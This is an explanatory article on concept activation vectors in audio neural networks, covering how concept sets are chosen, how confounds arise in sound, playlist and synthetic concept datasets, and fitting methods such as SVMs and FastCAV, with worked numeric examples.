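# Concept activation vectors in audio neural networks

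## Audio networks, hidden activations and human concepts

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's hidden activations that represents a property people can name, such as "striped" for a picture or "contrapuntal texture" for a piece of piano music. Researchers fit the direction using examples with and without the property. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs for image classifiers, and later work applied them to music and speech. Researchers mainly use CAVs to test whether a trained network represents a concept that was not among its training labels, and whether its predictions depend on that concept. For sound, a concept can be any property that listeners can name and illustrate with clips, such as vibrato, a female voice or a walking bass.

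### From a clip to a class score

A network that sorts music by genre might be given a ten-second recording of a jazz trio. The recording is a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings, and at a common rate of 16,000 readings per second it has 160,000 of them. Many networks take a spectrogram as input instead of the waveform. A spectrogram is a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other. To make one, software cuts the waveform into overlapping windows, a few hundredths of a second each, and computes how much energy each window has at each frequency. A mel-spectrogram spaces its frequency bands roughly as human hearing does, with narrow bands at low frequencies and wide bands at high ones. With 128 bands and 100 windows per second, the recording becomes a grid of 128 by about 1,000 cells, or bins.

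The grid then passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function (commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero). The layer's activation for a clip is the vector of numbers it outputs for that clip. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the grid, a layer outputs a stack of grids with H frequency positions, W time positions and C channels, one per filter. Flattening this stack gives a vector of H × W × C numbers. This vector can be very long and grows with the length of the clip, so researchers often average over time to get one short, fixed-length vector for the whole clip, called an embedding.

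The last layer outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each genre. A final function turns the logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the genre with the highest logit.

Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, trained a small network to classify music into five genres. Its input is 57 summary measurements of a three-second segment, including tempo, average energy and the centre of mass of the spectrum, rather than a spectrogram. The network has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 32 neurons, followed by an output layer that scores each genre. The activation of the last hidden layer therefore represents each segment as a point in a 32-dimensional space. The network labels 94% of segments correctly, so the positions of these points must contain a lot of information about genre. The accuracy figure doesn't show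 what other information they contain or what form it takes.

The method also requires a gradient. Here $f_l(x)$ is the activation of layer $l$ for the clip $x$, and $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, from that layer up to the logit of class $k$. The gradient of $h_{l,k}$ lists, for each number in the activation, how fast the logit changes when that number rises slightly. If a toy network had an activation of two numbers and computed the jazz logit as $3a_1 - 2a_2$, the gradient would be (3, −2), so the logit would rise with $a_1$ and fall with $a_2$. In a real network, where several non-linear layers follow layer $l$, the gradient differs from clip to clip.

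### The models that recur

Convolutional classifiers work on spectrograms in the way just described. The best-known family is the Pretrained Audio Neural Networks (PANNs), which *Transformation of audio embeddings into interpretable, concept-based representations* (2025) counts among the models behind recent gains in audio recognition. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST) instead cuts the spectrogram into small patches and relates every patch to every other through a mechanism called attention. HuBERT, for speech, and MERT, for music, are self-supervised encoders, which learn without human labels by predicting hidden stretches of a recording from the sound around them. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, has an encoder that turns a spectrogram into activations and a decoder that writes out the words. CLAP trains an audio encoder and a text encoder together so that a clip and its caption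 lie close together in a shared space. *Localizing Auditory Concepts in CNNs* examines a convolutional version of CLAP's audio encoder.

For studying concepts, the most important difference between audio networks is the type of output they produce. A genre classifier has a logit for "jazz", and one can take its gradient. HuBERT, MERT and CLAP's audio encoder produce embeddings without class scores, so anyone testing whether a concept affects their output must first decide what to count as the output.

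### What a heatmap leaves out

Das and Hitzler observe in their review of the field that most explanations of audio models are in terms of the input. The simplest kind, the saliency map, colours each spectrogram bin according to the gradient of a logit with respect to that bin, rather than with respect to hidden activations as above. *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2023) lists earlier work that instead used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain spoken-digit recognition and attention weights to explain music tagging. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs.

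A bright patch over the ears in a photograph of a cat is easy to interpret because viewers recognise ears. A bright patch around 2 kHz, three seconds into the jazz clip, is much harder to interpret because the piano, the cymbals and an overtone of the bass may all have energy there. Sounds add up in a spectrogram, whereas objects in a photograph mostly hide one another. Many of the properties that listeners care about also don't correspond to a single patch. Vibrato is a slight periodic wobble in pitch, counterpoint is a relation between several voices that unfolds over many seconds, and the mood of a song has no location. Foscarin, Hoedt and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-Based Techniques for "Musicologist-friendly" Explanations in a Deep Music Classifier*, argue that the importance of a single bin conveys little, and that musicologists therefore often cannot analyse what a trained system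 does. Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2022), in *Learning Unsupervised Hierarchies of Audio Concepts*, raise the same problem and suspect that it is worse for music than for images.

AudioLIME makes explanations audible by attributing a prediction to sources in the recording, such as the vocals or the drums, which a listener can play back. *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks* notes that this method requires the sound to be made up of known, meaningful sources. Even then, knowing that the vocals mattered does not tell a listener whether the singer's vibrato, gender or language made the difference. Das and Hitzler make the more general point that a map over the input can show which part of it mattered, but not what a hidden unit captures in terms a person would use.

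Kim and colleagues raised two further objections to saliency maps, both from work on images. Each map covers a single input, so a user who wants to know about a whole class has to inspect many maps and generalise by eye. The user also cannot choose which concept to examine.

They also tested whether people read saliency maps correctly. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then ran each network on pictures without captions to get an approximate ground truth, since a network that had relied on the captions would do badly. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps for two of the four noise levels and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the model. The workers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they felt very confident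 about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The concept-based scores for the same networks followed the ground truth closely. This is a poor result for saliency maps, but it covers only two saliency methods and three classes of picture. The workers didn't rate the concept scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have read those any better. It also doesn't measure how listeners cope with spectrograms.

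### Concepts as directions

Kim and colleagues proposed a way to relate a network's activations to the concepts people use. A network's state is a long vector, and its individual entries have no obvious meaning to a person and do not correspond to human concepts. Their method therefore defines a concept through examples. For stripes, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations at some layer. A linear classifier then finds the direction that leads from the random pictures towards the striped ones, which is the concept activation vector (CAV). The analyst next tests whether moving the activation of a zebra photograph a small step in this direction raises the zebra logit. The score for the class is the share of zebra photographs for which it does.

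Kim and colleagues found that, in two standard image networks, stripes mattered for classifying zebras and red for classifying fire engines. They also found a less welcome link between the concept "female" and the class "apron". None of these concepts was among the networks' class labels. The analyst did not have to retrain or alter the network, and 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to define some concepts.

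Foscarin and colleagues did similar work with a network that names the composer of a piano excerpt, choosing among 13. One concept they tested was the Alberti bass, an accompaniment common in the classical period in which the left hand plays the notes of a chord one after another. A semi-professional pianist wrote 30 excerpts containing it. A step in the Alberti-bass direction tended to raise the score for Mozart, and a step towards contrapuntal texture tended to raise the score for Bach, much as a musicologist would expect. But the Alberti-bass direction also raised the scores for Bach and Brahms, which looks odd. The researchers suspect that it partly captured the simple harmony of their examples. The counterpoint result deserves some suspicion too, because the counterpoint examples were all Bach fugues, and a direction that captured only Bach's general style would also have raised his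 score.

This network's input was a piano roll, a grid of 88 keys by 400 time steps derived from MIDI files, which store notes rather than audio. At the same conference in 2022, Afchar and colleagues worked from recordings. They treated 3,635 playlists from the streaming service Deezer as concepts, reasoning that people usually build a playlist around an idea. They fed mel-spectrograms of the tracks into MusiCNN, a pretrained convolutional music network, and fitted a CAV for each playlist at the second-to-last layer. On held-out tracks, the classifiers were right 83.8% of the time on average. They aimed to describe and organise music, not to explain MusiCNN's decisions, so the experiment has no equivalent of the zebra logit.

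In all these cases, someone has to supply the examples, and the quality of those examples limits the results. *ConceptCaps* (2026) attributes the method's slow spread in music research to the scarcity of clean concept datasets.

The standard name for this approach is CAV. The label "CCAV" sometimes appears, but it has no known established definition. Foscarin and colleagues use "C-CAV", short for channel-CAV, for a more specific kind of vector that has one entry per channel of a convolutional layer and ignores position in time and frequency. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) calls a vector of that shape a 1D-CAV, so even this narrower usage is not standard.

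### Three questions about a concept

Talk of what a network "knows" about vibrato or gender conflates three questions that need different evidence: whether the network encodes the concept, where it encodes it, and whether the output depends on it.

The linear classifier behind a CAV provides evidence of whether a network encodes a concept. If it can separate held-out clips with the concept from held-out clips without it, the activations carry some information that distinguishes the two sets. Whether that information is the concept itself depends on how the clips were chosen. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, warn that a CAV can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of examples without the concept. *Beyond Genre* (2025), which applies CAVs to music embeddings, points out that low classifier accuracy does not prove the concept absent, since the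 network may encode it in a way that no flat boundary can capture. Afchar and colleagues found that their classifiers could not tell Japanese jazz from British jazz. They attribute this to MusiCNN, whose activations apparently do not separate music that differs only in the language of the singing. A different representation of the same recordings might separate such music.

To find where a network represents a concept, researchers can train a classifier for it on each layer's activations. In image networks, Kim and colleagues found that classifiers for colours did well at every depth, while those for objects and people improved towards the output. They treat these accuracies as lower bounds, for the reason just given. *Localizing Auditory Concepts in CNNs* finds that intermediate layers in the convolutional encoder of the audio model CLAP sometimes do better on music and speech tasks than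 the model's final output, so a study that examines only the final embedding could miss a concept that an earlier layer represents well.

Neither kind of evidence shows that the network uses the concept. A genre classifier's activations may carry the singer's gender because gender shapes the spectrum, even though the later layers don't use it. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) makes this point about probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on frozen activations. A probe is trained separately from the network and may detect only a correlation between activation and concept. To show that the output depends on the concept, one has to either compute the output's gradient, as in the zebra case, or change the activations and observe the effect on the prediction.

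A thesis by Gautam addresses all three questions for one audio network, an AST trained only to classify genre. The network still represents musical instruments in its intermediate layers. When Gautam shifted the activations along directions for those instruments, the genre predictions changed. This indicates that the instrument representations affect the choice of genre and are not just a by-product of the sound.

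## Choosing the sounds that define a concept

To fit a CAV for vibrato at a given layer, an analyst supplies a concept set of clips with vibrato and a negative set of clips to contrast them with. The label "vibrato" isn't used in the fitting, so the CAV represents whatever distinguishes the two sets at that layer, and the label is the analyst's guess at what that is.

### A vibrato vector that detects violins

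Suppose the analyst gathers 50 clips of vibrato, all from solo violin recordings because vibrato is easy to find there, and draws 50 negative clips at random from a pop catalogue. The violin clips have a pitch wobble of about six cycles per second, but they also have a bowed string, a single melodic line, some concert-hall echo and no drums. Most of the pop clips differ in all these respects, though a few contain vibrato because pop singers use it. The classifier can use any of these differences to separate the two sets, and in most music networks the violin is probably a much easier cue than the wobble. The classifier would be right almost every time on held-out clips gathered the same way, and the analyst would have a violin direction labelled "vibrato". If a step along it raised a genre network's logit for classical music, she would conclude that the network relies on vibrato, when it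 may rely only on the violin.

Clips of violin notes without vibrato, and of singers or flautists with vibrato, would expose the mistake. A direction that represents violins puts the plain violin notes on the concept side of the boundary and most of the singers on the other side.

To repair the CAV, the analyst changes the negatives. She asks a violinist to play the same phrases with and without vibrato, in the same room and at the same distance from the microphone. Both sets now contain a bowed string, a single melodic line and the same echo, so the classifier can't use these to tell the sets apart, and vibrato is the main difference left. The CAV might still be specific to violins. Adding matched pairs from a cello and a flute makes it more general, and the analyst can test it on sung pairs that she left out of the fitting. If it separates sung vibrato from straight singing, it isn't specific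 to violins.

When nobody can record such pairs, a music generator may be able to supply them. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) uses pairs of text prompts that differ only in the words for one concept, such as tempo or mood. The original prompts come from MusicCaps, a dataset of 5,521 music clips with written descriptions. Music generated from the two prompts should differ mainly in that concept, although a generator may well change the instruments too when "sad" replaces "happy" in the prompt.

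A CAV can score well even when its training set contains no example of the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed this for images in *Probing the Probes*. Using ResNet50, a standard image network, they trained a linear classifier for each of 148 kinds of object on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then collected pictures that the classifier had wrongly labelled as containing, for example, a horse, and trained a second classifier with these in place of the horse pictures. On new pictures, the second classifiers reached an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the ordinary ones. The two vectors for an object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Some of this similarity is expected, since the second classifier was trained on pictures that the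 first had mistaken for the object. The 74% accuracy is harder to explain this way, and evidently a classifier can detect many horse pictures from surroundings such as grass and hay.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also replaced the test pictures' backgrounds with random ones. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, barely above guessing, though part of the drop may be because the pasted pictures looked odd. An audio version of this test would mix the vibrato notes over random backing tracks. For training, the researchers suggest hard negatives, which share the concept's usual surroundings but lack the concept. The plain violin notes are hard negatives for vibrato.

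### Confounds in sound

A confound is a property that differs between the two sets along with the concept. Audio has confounds similar to the pastures in pictures of horses, and some come from the way people record and store sound.

| Confound | How it enters the sets | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness | "Energetic" clips come from loud modern masters, the negatives from quieter ones | Bring every clip to the same level, and check that random changes in volume leave the result alone |
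| Recording quality | Concept clips come from old records or phones, negatives from studios | Draw both sets from the same source, or add the same noise and compression to both |
| Duration | Short effects padded with silence face full-length excerpts | Cut all clips to one length and avoid padding |
| Instrument | One instrument plays every example | Use the same instruments in both sets, in equal proportions |
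| Genre | The concept is common in one genre and rare in others | Take equal numbers of positives and negatives within each genre, as *Beyond Genre* does for singers' gender and language |
| Co-occurring sources | Applause clips also contain laughter | Include the other sound in both sets, or use isolated recordings |

The rows for loudness and duration are based on the fact that both change a spectrogram, not on an experiment that measured how far they shift a CAV. The effect of co-occurring sources has been measured, but in a full classifier. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained a network to recognise liquids from clips that all also contained a woman speaking. On similar test clips, its average recall across liquid and non-liquid clips was 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5. When the liquid clips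 had no voice, it was 0.58. A linear classifier fitted to a few dozen clips could learn the same shortcut.

Some controls remove part of the concept. Levelling the volume is sensible for "violin" but questionable for "energetic", since loudness is part of what listeners mean by the word. Levelling also doesn't remove every trace of loudness, because a trumpet played hard sounds brighter as well as louder. Before fitting the concept vector, an analyst can try to separate the two sets of sounds using only loudness, duration and a few summary measurements of the spectrum. If these measurements separate the sets when the concept should be unrelated to them, the sets need more matching.

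Two reasonable datasets can produce very different CAVs for the same concept. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, fitted CAVs for 32 visual concepts on one scene-recognition network, using pictures from each of two standard datasets in turn. The classifiers performed reasonably well on both, but the two vectors for the same concept had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.08. The researchers suspect that differences between the datasets are the cause. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the pictures in one and 0.5% in the other. Vectors fitted to limited data in a space with hundreds of dimensions also vary by chance, so 0.08 may overstate how far the meaning of the concept shifted.

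One recommendation is to choose examples that resemble the network's training data. This can conflict with the aim of matching examples so that they differ only in the concept. Violin exercises recorded in a practice room, each played with and without vibrato, isolate vibrato very well, but a network trained on commercial recordings may process them unusually. Commercial recordings are typical inputs but contain many confounds. It seems best to fit the CAV on matched pairs and then check it on ordinary recordings.

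Listening is an easy way to check a CAV. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of neckties by their similarity to a CAV for "model women", and the top three all showed women wearing neckties. An analyst can rank audio clips that weren't used to fit the CAV in the same way, then listen to the highest and lowest. If plain violin notes rank above sung vibrato for a vibrato CAV, the examples used to fit it need replacing.

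### Playlists as ready-made concept sets

Matched recordings take too much work to make for a study of thousands of concepts, so Afchar and colleagues used playlists from Deezer instead. The service's editors made 1,498 of them and ordinary users made 2,137. To increase variety, they chose user playlists with less popular artists. Each playlist had at least 40 tracks, with an average of 75, and together they contained 245,074 different tracks, each with a 30-second preview. They used 70% of each playlist's examples to train its classifier, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The negative examples came from outside the playlist.

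They then dropped the 192 playlists whose classifiers had a test accuracy below 70%, which left 3,443. The dropped ones included film soundtracks, charts and new releases, whose tracks needn't sound alike. But a classifier can pass the cut-off by learning something real about the tracks that the playlist's title describes poorly. The playlists titled "City sounds" followed by the name of a city, for example, ended up close to music of the 1960s, apparently because of their curator's taste.

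Many of the 3,443 vectors overlap, as one would expect for "rock" and "punk rock", so Afchar and colleagues arranged the concepts in a tree. They first measured how strongly the tracks of each playlist activate the other concepts:

$$S_{ij} = \text{average over tracks } x \text{ in playlist } i \text{ of } \sigma(v_j \cdot f(x))$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation for track $x$, $v_j$ is the CAV of playlist $j$ (including the classifier's constant term), and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. If $S_{ij}$ is at least one half, the algorithm links the two playlists, which produces 1.3 million links. It then ranks playlists by betweenness centrality, a measure of how many of the shortest routes between other playlists pass through a given one. It adds them to the tree from the most central to the least, attaching each to the most similar playlist already there. Broad concepts such as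 pop should sit near the top because they link to many different concepts, with niche ones such as bedroom pop below. The finished tree has 3,442 links.

The researchers first tried the method on a catalogue tagged by experts. The classifiers averaged 78.3% accuracy on its 219 genres and 71.3% on its 165 moods. In the resulting trees, 49.1% of genre links and 45.1% of mood links joined tags that the experts had put in the same group. The researchers call this promising but far from perfect. Some of the disagreements seem to come from how the experts grouped the tags. For example, one tree connected "Latin", "Latin influence", "Calypso" and "Ethnic Dance", which sound alike but belong to four different expert groups.

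Deezer's playlists have no expert grouping, so the researchers checked whether linked playlists had similar titles. Measured with a language model, the average similarity between linked titles was 0.35, compared with 0.24 in a random tree and 0.73 in a tree built from the titles themselves. Linked playlists were also closer together in listening logs than expected by chance. The audio-based tree therefore reflects some of the structure people give to music, but much less than the titles do. Some branches are hard to defend, such as the one that puts "Rock Christmas" under "LSD Trip", alongside "Stoner Rock" and "Summer of love".

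Playlists provide varied, real recordings and show how listeners group music, but nobody controls what else the tracks have in common. The tracks in a playlist for studying may be quiet, instrumental, slow and recent, and the playlist's CAV will mix all four properties. This mixture is useful for describing how people organise music, but it makes it hard to tell which of the four properties a classifier uses.

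### Synthetic music with known attributes

Sienkiewicz, Neumann and Modrzejewski built *ConceptCaps*, a dataset of 21,433 synthetic clips, to give analysts cleaner labels. They started with the 5,521 descriptions in MusicCaps and kept 1,890 that were clear, consistent and tagged in at least three categories, such as instrument, genre and mood. They then drew up a list of 200 attributes from these descriptions.

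They made the clips in three stages. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data and can generate new examples like it, learned which attributes tend to occur together. It could then produce new combinations while avoiding unlikely ones such as "quiet death metal". A version of the language model Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on the 1,890 descriptions, turned each list of attributes into a caption. MusicGen, a music generator from Meta, turned each caption into a 30-second clip. The dataset contains 178 hours of audio, and each clip is labeled with its original list of attributes.

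The first check used CLAP to compare the clips with their captions and found an average similarity of 0.56. This was higher than for LP-MusicCaps, a larger dataset whose captions also come from a language model. The human-written captions of MusicCaps included many excellent matches but also far more with a similarity near zero. These figures show that clips broadly fit their captions, but the clips with "slow tempo" could still differ from the negatives in more than tempo.

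The researchers used TCAV (testing with CAVs) scores, the class scores that Kim and colleagues computed for zebras and stripes, as evidence that the concepts are separable. They trained a convolutional network on GTZAN, a standard collection of 1,000 clips in ten genres, and it reached 80% accuracy. They then built balanced positive and negative sets for tempo and instrument concepts. "Slow tempo" scored about 0.8 for classical music and low for metal. "Acoustic guitar" scored about 0.9 for country, and "electric guitar" mattered for rock and metal but not for classical music.

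These results match what a musician would expect, but a confounded CAV's results would too. The autoencoder is designed to reproduce the combinations found in real music, so clips with acoustic guitar are more likely than others to be folk or country. Unless the negatives have the same mix of genres, the "acoustic guitar" direction may partly represent country, which could explain a high score for that genre. The paper reports no accuracies for the classifiers behind the CAVs and no significance tests, so the scores are weak evidence that the sets isolate their concepts.

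The dataset does allow better controls. Because every clip has a list of attributes, an analyst can select folk clips with and without acoustic guitar. All clips also have the same length and come from the same generator, so two rows of the table above do not apply. But MusicGen produced no voices, even when the caption included them. A concept set for "female vocals" taken from these labels would contain no singing, and a CAV fitted to it would represent whatever accompaniment MusicGen generates for such captions.

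### Concepts defined by words

With a model such as CLAP, an analyst can skip the clips altogether. CLAP's text encoder turns the word "splashing" into a vector in the same space as the audio embeddings, and this vector can serve as the concept direction. Zhang, Thomaz and Lu use thousands of these vectors at once in *Transformation of audio embeddings into interpretable, concept-based representations*. They took the 2,000 most frequent English tags, without expletives, from FSD50K, a dataset of over 50,000 sounds tagged by people, and looked for a small selection of tags whose vectors add up to the embedding of a given clip:

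$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} \; \lVert Cw - z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Here $z$ is the clip's audio embedding, each column of the matrix $C$ is the text vector of one tag, and $w$ holds one weight per tag. The first term is small when the weighted sum of tag vectors is close to the clip's embedding. The second term is the sum of the weights multiplied by $\lambda$, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. A higher $\lambda$ leaves fewer tags. The weights can't be negative, because people find it easier to understand that a clip contains some splashing than that it contains a negative amount of barking. With $\lambda$ at 0.15, a clip keeps 35 to 45 tags.

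To test whether the tags preserve the information in the embedding, the researchers rebuilt each embedding from 90 to 100 tags. They then classified each sound, without further training, by finding the class name with the closest text vector. Accuracy on city sounds (the UrbanSound8K dataset) was 82.8% with the rebuilt embeddings and 82.3% with the originals. The corresponding figures were 93.7% and 93.9% on ESC-50, a set of 50 everyday sounds, and 82.1% and 80.0% on vocal sounds such as coughs. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, so rebuilding the embeddings seems to lose little accuracy. About 20 to 40 tags gave similar classification accuracy, but matching clips to written captions became clearly worse with 60 or fewer.

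People may struggle with even 40 tags. In an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, 125 online workers recognised 72% of the concepts in a picture when the explanation used 8 concepts and 57% when it used 32. Most wanted explanations with no more than 32 concepts.

The tags, averaged over a whole class, can describe a dataset that is too large to listen to in full. For clips labelled "beach", the top tags after "beach" itself were "splashing" and "children", which suggests busy holiday beaches. Finding this out doesn't require a playlist or a hand-made concept set, but the method only works for models with a shared space for text and sound.

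It also inherits the text encoder's mistakes. For a test clip captioned "A person is pouring something metal into a dish," the strongest tag was "rainstick" with one vocabulary, "coffee" with a second that had been cleaned of misspellings and synonyms, and "coin-spinning" with a third built by grouping similar tags. All three vocabularies also produced some form of "rattle". The version led by "coffee" rebuilt the embedding slightly better than the others, with a cosine similarity of 0.87 versus 0.86, so a close fit doesn't guarantee that the names are right. If the best word is missing from the vocabulary, neighbouring words take its place, and the analyst can't repair a bad direction by choosing better negatives.

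Concepts defined by words need to be checked against audio. *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (2026) tests a method that picks out a few internal features for a word such as "piano". It checks whether those features are active in clips that people tagged with the word, and whether a small classifier can detect the concept from those features alone.

When "furious" replaces "calm" in a text, the score for how well the text fits a clip may drop because of the sound or merely because the wording changed. *MQAScore* (2026) therefore also substitutes a concept close in meaning, such as "peaceful". If "furious" changes the score much more than "peaceful" does, the clip itself probably explains the difference.

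### Letting a captioning model find the concepts

A CAV or a list of tags can only reveal a shortcut that somebody thought to include. Bolaños and colleagues wanted to find shortcuts without guessing them in advance and without access to a classifier's activations. Their pipeline cuts a clip into tenth-of-a-second segments, silences different segments, and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a simple model to estimate how much each segment matters, keeps the most important tenth, and silences the rest. Six audio-language models, which take sound and answer in text, describe what remains. A text-only language model then takes the captions for 30 clips of a class and proposes five recurring concepts that set the class apart. The pipeline keeps a concept if at least three of the six captioning models support it.

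The researchers built the shortcuts into the training data so that they would know the right answers. They picked five targets and paired each with a companion sound: applause with laughter, dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with male speech, and liquids with female speech. For each pair, they trained one network on target clips that contained the companion and another on target clips without it. Every dataset had 500 clips per class. A network counted as having learned the shortcut if its recall was significantly lower on target clips without the companion. Four of the five networks trained with companions met this criterion, all except the one trained on dogs with clocks.

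The pipeline identified three of the four shortcuts. It returned "Laughter" for applause, "Male Speech" for cars and "Speaking" for liquids, and none of these labels appeared for the networks trained without the companion sound. It returned only "Continuous Sound" for birds with wind, so a person would have to listen to recognise the wind. It did not report a clock for the dogs.

Some of its other answers were wrong. For the network trained on applause without laughter, the concepts included "Explosion", apparently because dense clapping resembles a blast, and "Beep". Half of the 30 applause clips had music tags, and the researchers think that music cut off abruptly sounds like a beep to the captioning models. The small dog's high-pitched noises were labeled "Sneezing". The vote among six models didn't filter out these errors. "Beep" and "Sneezing" each got four votes, while "Applause" got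 only three in the same list. The models evidently share some errors, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm a label. Relying on the best single model is also risky, because nobody could have known beforehand that only Audio Flamingo Next would name the wind.

The pipeline also selects moments in time and keeps everything audible in them. When laughter and applause overlap, the captioning models receive both, and a reader can't tell from the captions which one changed the classifier's output. The researchers could tell because they had matching test clips with and without the laughter. Someone auditing an unfamiliar classifier would have to collect such clips after reading the concepts. The same clips could then serve as the concept and negative sets for a laughter CAV.

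## Fitting a concept vector to activations

Once the clips are ready, computing a CAV takes a few lines of code, but the analyst has to choose how to turn each activation into a vector and which linear method to use. Different methods can produce different CAVs from the same clips.

### The procedure

Kim and colleagues designed the basic algorithm for images, and it carries over to audio almost unchanged:

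1. Choose a layer of the network.
2. Run every clip in both sets through the network and record the layer's activations.
3. Turn each activation into a vector of the same length, either by flattening it or by averaging over time, frequency or both.
4. Set some clips aside and fit a linear classifier to the vectors of the rest.
5. Take the normal to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept set, and scale it to length 1. This is the CAV.
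6. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the clips set aside.
7. Draw new negatives and repeat.

A linear classifier gives each activation $a$ the score $w \cdot a + b$, where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training. It assigns a clip to the concept set if the score is positive. The points with a score of zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. The normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary, is the weight vector $w$.

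Analysts often fit a CAV at several layers. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) ranked visual textures by how early and how accurately a CAV could detect them as the image network ResNet50 trained. "Wave" ranked first in the first of the network's four blocks but 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout. Each layer has its own activation space, so an analyst can compare CAV accuracies between layers but not the vectors.

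With 120 clips and 100,000 activation dimensions, some hyperplane will perfectly separate almost any two sets of clips, even random ones. Accuracy on the training clips is therefore uninformative, and the clips set aside in step 4 are essential. Accuracy on a small held-out set is still noisy, with a standard error of roughly 8 percentage points for an accuracy of about 80% on 24 clips. Excerpts from the same recording should all go on the same side of the split, or the classifier may do well by recognising the recording.

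Step 7 repeats the fit because, as Kim and colleagues point out, even a random set of pictures produces a CAV, so a single CAV is weak evidence. They typically run the fit 500 times with different random examples and check whether the results are consistent.

### Flattening or pooling

Kim and colleagues flatten convolutional layers, so every position in the grid keeps its own entries. If an audio network's layer outputs 512 channels at 8 frequency positions and 60 time positions for a ten-second clip, flattening gives a vector of 245,760 numbers. Averaging over time (one form of pooling) leaves 4,096, and averaging over both time and frequency leaves 512, one per channel. The last vector has the same shape as the channel-CAV of Foscarin and colleagues.

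After flattening, a vibrato that starts at second two affects different entries of the vector than one that starts at second six, so the classifier needs examples of both. Pooling over time avoids this but discards the order of events, which matters for concepts that unfold over time. Averaging over time but not frequency keeps the frequency positions, which may help with concepts tied to a register, such as a walking bass. Taking the maximum may better suit a brief sound such as a cough, which a ten-second average would dilute. These are expectations based on the arithmetic of pooling, not measured effects on audio CAVs.

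Many networks average activations over time shortly before the output, and a CAV fitted after that step needs no further pooling. In an earlier layer, like the one in the example above, a CAV fitted to averages has 512 entries, while the gradient of a logit has 245,760. To combine the two, the analyst copies the CAV to every position, which amounts to adding the concept equally throughout the clip.

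### Six clips in two dimensions

Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers per clip. Three clips with vibrato have the activations (3, 2), (4, 1) and (5, 3), and three without it have (1, 2), (0, 1) and (2, 0). The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation without vibrato from the average with it. The average is (4, 2) with vibrato and (1, 1) without, so the difference is (3, 1). Dividing by its length, which is about 3.16, gives the CAV (0.95, 0.32).

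This vector also works as a classifier if the boundary passes through (2.5, 1.5), halfway between the two averages. The score is then $3a_1 + a_2 - 9$. The concept clips score 2, 4 and 9, and the negatives score −4, −8 and −3, so all six are on the correct side. A new clip at (2, 1) scores −2 and counts as having no vibrato.

A support vector machine (SVM), the most common choice for CAVs, finds the boundary with the widest empty margin on either side. Only the clips nearest the boundary determine it, in this case (3, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 0), and its normal is (2, 1). This is about 8 degrees from the mean difference, a cosine similarity of 0.99. But an unusual clip far from the boundary can change the mean difference without changing the SVM's normal. If the clip at (5, 3) moves to (8, 3), the mean difference changes to (4, 1), while the normal stays at (2, 1).

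Logistic regression converts the score into a probability and finds the weights that make the correct labels most probable. When some boundary separates the clips perfectly, larger weights always fit better, so the software adds a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation. On these six clips, logistic regression returns almost the same direction as the SVM when the penalty is very weak, and almost the mean difference when it is very strong. Schnoor and colleagues derive the strong-penalty result for ridge regression, another penalised linear method, when the two sets are equally large. The strength of the penalty, which many users leave at its default, can therefore change the direction of the vector.

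### The mean difference as a shortcut

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose using averages instead of training a classifier. Their method, FastCAV, takes the vector from the average of all clips to the average of the concept clips:

$$v_{\text{fast}} = \mu_C - \mu_{\text{all}}$$

In the example, this is (4, 2) − (2.5, 1.5) = (1.5, 0.5), which is half the mean difference and points the same way.

The researchers compared FastCAV with an SVM on image networks, using 60 pictures of each concept and 60 random pictures, and repeated this with 30 different random sets. FastCAV was 46.4 times as fast on average and up to 63.6 times as fast. For ViT-B/16, a widely used image transformer, computing one vector took 1.1 seconds instead of 50.5. On one of the eight networks, the SVM computations would have taken more than four days, so the researchers stopped them. On the other seven, FastCAV was one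 or two percentage points more accurate in six cases and three points less accurate in one. These differences are small compared with the variation between concepts. On medical concepts in chest X-rays, FastCAV was again much faster than an SVM and about as accurate (72% against 71%).

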